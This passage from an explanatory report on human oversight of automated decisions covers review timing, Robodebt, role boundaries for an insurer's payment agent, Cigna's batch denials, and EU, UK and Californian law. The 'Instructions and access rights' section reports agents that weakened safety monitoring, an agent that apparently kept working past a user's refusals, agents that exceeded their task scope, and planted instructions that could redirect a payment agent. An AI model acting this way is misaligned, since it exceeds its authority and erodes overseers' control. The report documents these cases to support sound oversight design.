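Reports from users suggest that recovery often fails. Among the file misuse cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome of recovery, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report a serious loss than one they fixed quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Still, little research on agents addresses the problem. Only 27 of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey offer any way to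 roll back.

### When checking first is better

Suppose the insurer has decided to review a payment and only needs to choose when. As before, p is the chance of an error, d the catch rate, L the loss and c the cost of a review. Checking first also delays the payment, which costs w. If the insurer checks afterwards, it recovers a share r of the loss on each wrong payment it catches.

The expected cost of checking first is

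c + w + p × (1 − d) × L.

The expected cost of checking afterwards is

c + p × (1 − d) × L + p × d × L × (1 − r).

Both include the review and the errors the reviewer misses, so those terms cancel out. Checking first is cheaper when

p × d × L × (1 − r) > w.

The left side is the loss that a later review would find but not recover. The table gives this loss for each of the insurer's two groups of payments. If a delay would cost more than this, checking afterwards is the better choice.

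| Share of the loss the insurer can recover | Riskier payments (9.2% wrong) | Other payments (0.2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $44.16 | $0.96 |
| 40% | $26.50 | $0.58 |
| 70% | $13.25 | $0.29 |
| 90% | $4.42 | $0.10 |

If the insurer can recover 70%, it should check a riskier payment before sending it when the delay costs less than $13.25, and any other payment when the delay costs less than $0.29. Payments wait for the evening file anyway, so a check during the day causes very little delay, and checking the riskier group before payment is clearly better.

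For urgent actions, review afterwards can be better. Suppose the agent also sends tow trucks to stranded drivers at $150 a trip, and 2% of the trips are unnecessary. Even if the insurer can never recover the money, checking first gains only $1.80 a trip, which hardly justifies making a driver wait another 20 minutes.

The formula doesn't establish that a review is worthwhile. For a payment in the safer group, a $2 review saves $0.96 if done before the payment and $0.67 if done after, so neither is worthwhile except as part of a sample. Later review also needs a higher error rate to pay for itself. At a recovery rate of 70%, the threshold rises from the 0.42% calculated earlier to 0.60%.

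The comparison assumes that both reviews cost the same and catch the same share of errors. A later reviewer may do better, because more evidence is available. If d₁ is the catch rate before the action and d₂ the rate afterwards, checking first is cheaper when

p × L × (d₁ − r × d₂) > w.

With d₁ at 60%, r at 70% and no cost of delay, a later reviewer would have to catch more than 86% of wrong payments to do better than checking first. If the two reviews differ in cost, the insurer should add the extra cost of checking first to w, or subtract the saving.

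The value of r should be net of the cost of recovering the money, and it usually falls over time, since a garage may spend the money or close. It also leaves out harm to other people. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay for a repair, the insurer can pay later, but the claimant may have lost a job for lack of a car.

False alarms also have different consequences. A false alarm before payment makes a garage wait for its money, while one afterwards leads the insurer to demand money the garage doesn't owe.

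### Judging results before releasing them

A reviewer who checks before an action usually sees only a proposal, while one who checks afterward sees what happened but may be too late to prevent harm. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for automated checks. Its system reduces the trade-off by letting the agent finish its work in private and holding back anything that would reach the outside world.

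In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating a computer failure summarises logs that contain a secret key and prepares a message to the staff on call. As with the supplier invoices described earlier, the danger comes from the combination of steps. Cordon keeps file changes in a temporary copy and the message in an outbox, then checks the whole task and releases or discards everything together.

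Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which unprotected agents had caused harmful effects. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison probably favours Cordon, because most existing defences examine one action at a time and these tasks involved several connected steps.

The insurer could use this method for its storm claims by holding the letter and the payments until a clerk has seen the complete claim. It would not work for every step, because the agent can't hold back a request to a builder if it needs the builder's estimate to continue. A check before payment also can't show whether the builder will later do the work properly.

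### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation acts first and relies on the people affected to find its mistakes. The scheme was itself a kind of later review, because from 2015 the Department of Human Services compared past benefit payments with tax records to find people it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, published its findings in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of the scheme.

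Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which the two sets of income figures differed, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. The department could demand money only after these steps. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many as staff would have reviewed in three years. The commission thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money. So the department was extending its review to cases where an overpayment was presumably less likely, while removing the checks that staff had made before it demanded money.

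The tax records gave annual income, but a person's entitlement to benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. Robodebt filled the gap by averaging. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat the person as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits without reporting it. (It sometimes averaged over a shorter period that the employer had given, but those dates could be wrong too.)

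The department then raised a debt unless the person could show that the figure was wrong. Recipients had to check the figure themselves, without the evidence or help that a reviewer needs. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. Other people correctly confirmed their annual income, but the department hadn't warned them that it would average the amount and use it against them.

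In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected most people to receive a debt based on an average that nobody had checked.

Some people appealed and won, but the department kept using averages. According to The Canberra Times, the department didn't appeal against Terry Carney's 2017 rulings at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, or against similar rulings that followed. A further appeal would have made the cases public. Without one, the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases, and the fault remained. Reviewing a random sample can reveal a fault, but it doesn't correct most individual cases.

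Outside review failed too. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme was operating within the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

The government also had a financial reason not to stop. It expected the budget measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and would have lost most of those savings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) recounts the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but that the government chose "to double down". There were about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and more than 900,000 afterwards. A later government from a rival party wrote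 the response and had a political reason to stress its predecessor's faults, but the finding is the commission's and the figures come from evidence to the inquiry.

The government stopped relying on averages alone after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method were unlawful. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, which is about $2,000 each. The government later cancelled the debts and promised to repay the money, but repayment couldn't undo years of distress.

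Under the earlier formula, checking first would have been the better choice. Much of the harm couldn't be undone, and delay would have mattered little because some of the supposed debts were already five years old. But an approval step alone wouldn't necessarily have been enough. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff still relied on the tax data when people didn't reply. An effective check would have required staff to obtain evidence of fortnightly income before raising a debt.

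Checking a small sample could also have exposed the fault. If a quarter of the debts were wrong, properly investigating ten would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one wrong debt. But government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, so lack of information was probably not the main obstacle.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, and a body with power to audit the systems that make them. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection. Senior officials, it said, should hear about important tribunal rulings. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's formal recommendations, at least in principle. An insurer could similarly suspend its demands for repayment while a garage disputes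 them, and have someone outside the claims department look for patterns in successful appeals.

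## Who may decide what: role boundaries and accountability

A role boundary is a limit on what the system, or a particular person, may decide. An insurer that wants to be able to suspend a disputed repayment demand, or stop its agent altogether, has to decide beforehand who can do so.

Five parties usually share the decisions. The agent chooses the steps of a task within its limits. The user assigns the task and may add restrictions, such as a garage to avoid. The reviewer decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. A manager sets the policy, including the agent's limits and the number of reviewers. The developer builds the controls that the others rely on, such as the pause before a payment.

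One person often fills several of these roles. Someone who uses an agent at home is user, reviewer and manager at once. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users, who have few of the tools they need to do it well. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the work more evenly in guidance that draws on the practices of leading AI companies. Developers build the mechanism that makes an agent stop and ask, and the organisation using the agent decides when it must do so. If an agent passes work to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep oversight consistent along the whole chain.

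### An allocation for the insurer's agent

The table shows one way to divide authority over the insurer's payments. The $5,000 limit is invented and applies to the total for each claim.

| Action | Agent's authority | Who decides | How the insurer enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files and compare invoices | May do alone | Agent | Read-only access to open claims |
| Pay a lower-risk claim, up to $5,000 | May do alone | Agent | Payment system accepts only registered garages and approved estimates |
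| Pay a riskier claim, up to $5,000 | May propose | One clerk | Payment system requires approval of that exact payment |
| Pay any claim above $5,000 | May propose | Two clerks | Payment system requires approvals from two accounts |
| Refuse a claim | May propose | A qualified claims assessor | Agent can't send refusal letters |
| Add a garage or change its bank details | Never | Supplier records team | Agent can't edit supplier records |
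| Change the agent's limits | Never | Claims manager and risk manager together | Agent can't open the settings |
| Stop the agent | May stop itself | Any clerk | A switch cuts off its access to payments |
| Restart the agent | Never | Claims manager and risk manager together | Agent needs new login credentials |

A single clerk can stop the agent, but restarting it requires two managers. Clerks can act alone because a stop may come too late if they have to find a manager first. A needless stop does little harm, since payments wait for the evening file anyway. The stop switch acts at the payment system, so it works whether or not the agent responds to a stop command.

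Changing a limit also takes two people, because a bad limit affects every later payment. A clerk who wrongly approves a payment loses the insurer $800, but a manager who accidentally adds a zero to the $5,000 limit lets the agent pay large claims without review until somebody notices. The managers should test a new limit on past payments before using it.

People can find it hard to write good limits in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes Yan's experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants also set most of their standing rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions.

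### Instructions and access rights

The insurer can tell the agent never to change a garage's bank details, or it can give the agent an account without permission to change them. Unlike the instruction, which the agent has to understand and follow, the account restriction still works if the agent misreads its task or an attacker takes control of it.

Bengio and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, under which an agent has only the access its current task requires. An agent settling a storm claim, for example, could open that claimant's file only until the claim closes. They also recommend giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire and that the agent can't pass on. If the agent logs in as a clerk instead, it may gain the clerk's power to approve payments, and the insurer's records won't show which of them approved a payment.

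Access rights can leave gaps. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's argument that an agent needs limits on both files and network access, because an agent restricted in only one may be able to use the other to get around the restriction. Access rights also can't prevent wrong uses of a permitted action, such as paying a registered garage for a repair the policy doesn't cover, so the insurer still needs instructions for those cases.

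Agents can interpret routine instructions too broadly. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which agents took such instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving agents no access to the monitoring system.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published the same month, has some evidence on whether agents respect a refusal. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. One interviewee was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to require permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals.

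The researchers point out that an agent which continues after a refusal hasn't necessarily bypassed it, since it may have found another way the user would accept. This interviewee couldn't tell which had happened. The account is also one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore refusals.

Other interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it also changed others. Narrower access would have prevented this.

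A refusal can be ambiguous. The researchers distinguish "you may not read my password file" from "do not attempt anything that requires my password". Suppose the insurer's clerk rejects an $800 payment as a duplicate. The agent could obey that refusal literally and still propose two payments of $400 for the same repair. The clerk should be able to reject all further payments for that repair, and the payment system should enforce the decision.

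### Separation of duties and second approvals

Businesses have long divided the steps of a payment among several people so that nobody can commit fraud alone. In a 1987 paper on commercial and military computer security, David Clark and David Wilson gave the example of a purchase in which different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise payment. Getting a false invoice paid should then require some of them to conspire.

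An organisation can easily lose this protection by letting one agent do every step. If the insurer's agent could both register a garage and pay it, a mistake or a planted instruction could lead it to pay a garage that doesn't exist. Using two agents helps only if they have separate access rights and neither can instruct the other.

Requiring two people to approve a payment can catch mistakes as well as fraud. On an average day, 18.4 of the insurer's 200 riskier payments are wrong. A clerk who catches 60% of them misses about 7.4. If a second clerk independently catches 60% of those, the two clerks together catch 84% of the wrong payments. The insurer avoids another 4.4 wrong payments, worth about $3,500, and the extra reviews cost less than $400. On these figures, the insurer should require two approvals for all the riskier payments, not just those above $5,000.

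The clerks' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Suppose half of the wrong payments are obvious and every clerk catches them, while each clerk independently catches only 20% of the rest. One clerk still catches 60% overall, but two together catch only 68%. The second approval then saves about $1,200 a day, which is still more than it costs.

A second approval can also make each clerk less careful, because each expects the other to find any problem. If both catch rates fell below about 37%, the two clerks together would catch fewer wrong payments than one careful clerk. The second clerk should therefore decide without seeing the first clerk's answer, and the insurer should measure each clerk's catch rate separately.

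Some organisations reserve the second approval for senior staff. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after several outages, would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. Senior engineers could help catch faults that take experience to recognise, but they are usually few, and reviewing every AI-assisted change could quickly overload them.

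### Independence, competence and targets

A reviewer with the formal power to reject a decision may still have good reasons not to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result, but EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

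Targets can have a similar effect without any order from a manager. According to the EDPS, performance targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded the volume of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly. The insurer's clerk can review 200 payments in about 6.7 hours at two minutes each. A target of 300 in the same time would leave 80 seconds per payment, and the easiest way to meet it would be to approve anything that looks normal.

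The insurer could protect its reviewers' independence by having them report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on how quickly claims are paid. It also shouldn't reward rejections, because that would give reviewers a reason to stop valid payments. If it wants a target, it could combine how many planted errors each reviewer catches with how many valid payments they stop.

Independence is of little use without competence. EDPS recommends that reviewers learn what the system can and can't do, study examples of its failures, and know which actions they can take. They also need to know whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm, and what criteria to apply when there is no single right answer. (EU law requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.)

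Reviewers should also decide only what they are competent to judge. A clerk who can spot a duplicate invoice may not be able to judge whether a patient needed a blood test, and should pass that decision to someone who can.

### Cigna's batch denials

Qualified doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed denials so quickly that their review may have been only nominal. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 on a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A program compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it appropriate. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the program sent the claim for denial to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims.

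Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna also had a financial reason to want speed. Processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to review it. PxDx made small claims cheap to refuse. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that doing so would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered, and save about $2.4 million.

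Appeals were unlikely to correct many wrong denials, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. The test had found a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no earlier record of one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it was justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

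Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company has said that only a small subset of services goes through the process (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

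Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, checking for a mismatch takes little medical judgement, and a program may do it more consistently than a doctor. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, and Cigna shouldn't count it as a medical review. Other cases need judgement, such as van Terheyden's, where the test was the way to establish the diagnosis. Even if reviews averaged 12 seconds, ten times the reported figure, a doctor could hardly read a patient's file in that time.

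Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge, Dale Drozd, allowed part of the case to proceed. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three plaintiffs for lack of standing because, according to Cigna, its PxDx algorithm hadn't evaluated their claims. The ruling didn't decide whether Cigna had broken the law, because at that stage a judge considers only whether a claim is plausible.

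The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

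### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

The California plaintiffs also rely on a state law under which only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. California added a rule, effective January 2025, that an AI tool may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and that the clinician who decides must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

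These laws cover denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals, which makes sense because a wrong refusal harms the patient. Making sure that the clinician actually decides is harder. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" a program's output would have difficulty complying with the state's requirements. To detect this, a regulator would need records of whether the doctor opened the patient's file, how long the review took and how often the doctor disagreed with the program. Arizona's wording comes closest to ruling out batch signatures, but a doctor could still click through the denials one at a time.

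### Who takes the blame

A medical director signed van Terheyden's denial letter, but other people at Cigna had designed the list and the batch process. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the director's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system's failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

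One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected after ice interfered with the speed sensors. The pilots, who had too little training in handling such a failure by hand, didn't recognise that the aircraft had stalled. Elish argues that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, so a system that depends on them doing so makes human error likely.

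The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although the safety board had also blamed Uber. The operator could have been watching the road instead of a phone, but an operator who deserves some of the blame can still receive far more than their share.

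EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the whole system after a failure. If a controller misses an alert, the organisation should ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage and why the procedures were inadequate, rather than why the controller didn't stop the failure.

Spreading responsibility across a whole system may leave nobody feeling obliged to fix its problems. If a claimant complains about a wrong refusal, the clerk can blame the agent, the manager can blame the clerk and the developer can blame the manager's settings. Naming one accountable person gives claimants and regulators someone who must answer to them, and gives that person a reason to look for problems early. The US market access rule takes this approach by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls.

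The accountable person should be someone with the power to change how the system works. For the insurer's agent, that is the claims manager, who can have the agent stopped, ask for more clerks and, with the risk manager's agreement, lower the limits. If a more senior manager refuses to pay for those clerks, responsibility for the resulting errors should move to that manager. Clerks would still answer for their own conduct, such as approving a payment despite a clear warning on the screen. They shouldn't have to answer for errors that happened because no warning appeared or because their targets left no time to read it.

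A named manager could become a scapegoat too, especially if the fault lay in software the manager could not inspect. The insurer's contract with the developer should therefore require the developer to help investigate failures and pay for those it causes. Bengio and colleagues note that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage, so the insurer should settle these terms before the agent makes its first payment.

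## What the law counts as human oversight

An insurer can settle by contract who pays for its agent's mistakes, but the law decides whether a clerk's approval counts as human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to provide human oversight for certain AI systems. Data protection laws in the EU, the UK and California instead give people extra rights when a computer has made an important decision about them without enough human involvement. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans could have to comply with both kinds of law.

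### What the AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people for loans, jobs or public benefits. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 covers the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. These must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

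- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

This list largely covers two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to judge it. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a system that acts by itself while somebody watches can comply. Canada's federal directive has gone further by requiring a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels.

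The provision on automation bias looks weak because it relies on awareness, which may not change what overseers do. It requires providers to help overseers stay aware of the bias. In the JRC's experiment, researchers warned professionals that one AI system might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it as readily as the fair one.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments left this duty unchanged. The deployer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists related duties. A deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system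 and alert the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Article 26 doesn't specify how long a review should take. A bank that allowed its clerks ten seconds to review each loan would find it hard to argue that it had given them the necessary support, but no provision settles the question.

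### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. They can work for different organisations, and one can be the system's operator, according to the explanatory text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

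The word "separately" matters because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may add very little, as with the insurer's second approvals.

EU or national law can also set the rule aside as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Police who use such a system on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They also can't take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

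### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT.

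An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The high-risk duties apply to a credit-scoring system put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. The regulation's preamble extends this exemption to new copies of the same type and model, so a provider could apparently sell an unchanged 2027 system to another bank in 2030 without meeting the duties. COBALT points out that the regulation doesn't specify how big a change has to be. Many AI systems change often, so they may not stay exempt for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

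The delay happened mainly because technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

Providers therefore have little official guidance on how effective oversight must be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. How much Article 14 achieves could depend on which tests are used. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a loan system has an override button and that the clerk has attended a course. Only an experiment, such as planting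 wrong refusals among the real ones, would show whether the clerk uses the button to correct mistakes.

### Adding a person doesn't make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk duties by having a person confirm every output. A system's category depends on its intended purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. For example, a program that scores loan applicants is high-risk whether or not a clerk confirms its refusals.

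Human involvement can indirectly help a system qualify for an exemption under the Act. The exemption covers some systems that only do a narrow procedural task, prepare for a later assessment or improve work that a person has already finished. The provider can cite what people do as evidence that the system's role is that small. No system that profiles people can use the exemption, and scoring somebody's creditworthiness is a form of profiling. A provider also can't qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the guidelines treat parts that jointly influence a decision, including AI agents that work together, as one system.

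The guidelines still appear to be a draft. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also plans separate guidance on the duties themselves.

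These rules probably don't cover the insurer's payments agent. Annex III is an exhaustive list of high-risk uses, and its insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An agent that pays garages could lose the insurer $16,000 a day without being high-risk under the Act, because the category is about harm to people's health, safety and rights.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

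The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the bank. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan is a standard example. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

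Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight has to be more than a token gesture, so a bank cannot avoid the article by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

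In December 2023, the Court of Justice dealt with a different way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

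The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

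The judgment shifts the focus from the person who signs the refusal to whatever determined it. Its limits are less clear, because the Court set no percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score and the case involved two separate companies. A bank that calculates its own scores can at least explain them, so the concern about a gap is weaker there.

### The British and Californian tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but it lets ministers make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

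The same Act made it easier for organisations to automate decisions. Most automated decisions no longer need one of the three grounds in Article 22, though stricter limits remain for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must instead tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's privacy regulator adopted more specific rules in 2025, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. A business avoids them if a person is involved who meets three requirements:

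- The person knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- The person reviews and analyses the output, along with any other relevant information.
- The person has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The Californian test is the easiest to check. An investigator can find out whether the reviewer opened the other information, whereas people may reasonably disagree about whether involvement was "meaningful". But a precise test is also easier to satisfy without a real review, for example by having the reviewer open every file for a moment.

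### A clerk who confirms refusals in ten seconds

Suppose a bank's AI model scores loan applications and recommends which to refuse. A trained clerk sees the applicant's name, the score and the recommendation. The clerk has the authority to reject a recommendation but almost never does, and confirms each refusal in ten seconds without opening the application.

| Law | Main test | Likely result for this clerk | What the bank must then do |
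|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whether the decision was solely automated, or whether the bank drew strongly on another company's score | Automated | Have one of the three grounds and, in most cases, offer human intervention and a way to contest the refusal |
| UK's 2025 Act | Whether human involvement was meaningful, considering the role of profiling | Not meaningful | Inform the applicant, accept comments, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the refusal |
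| California's rules | Whether a person who understood the output analysed it with other relevant information and could change the decision | Fails, because the clerk looked at nothing else | Give notice, explain the decision on request, and offer an opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a person |

If the score came from an agency such as SCHUFA, the agency would also have made an automated decision under the GDPR and would need its own legal ground. In California, the result may make no practical difference for many bank loans, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by a federal financial privacy law. The same test would still apply to an employer whose manager confirmed rejections of job applicants in ten seconds.

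None of the three laws sets a minimum time, and ten seconds is sometimes enough. If the bank doesn't lend to people under 18, a clerk can check an applicant's date of birth in that time. But the time spent is evidence of what the clerk could have considered, and ten seconds is not enough to weigh somebody's income, debts and explanation for a missed payment.

The bank could try to fix the problem by giving the clerk the full application and ten minutes to read it. That would probably satisfy the British and Californian tests, but it might not be enough under the SCHUFA judgment if the bank bought its scores from an agency. If careful clerks still refused 97% of applicants with low scores, the agency's score might count as the decision, even though the clerks might agree with it so often simply because it is accurate. The Court's test depends on the score's influence, which is hard to separate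 from its accuracy without records of cases where the score was wrong.

Failing the tests doesn't automatically make the refusal invalid. These laws mostly let the bank automate the refusal if it provides the safeguards, unlike the US state laws that reserve medical denials for clinicians. The main safeguard is a review that the applicant has to request. Cigna's estimate that 5% of patients would appeal suggests that few may do so. So the applicants who get a careful human decision may mostly be those with the time and confidence to ask for one.

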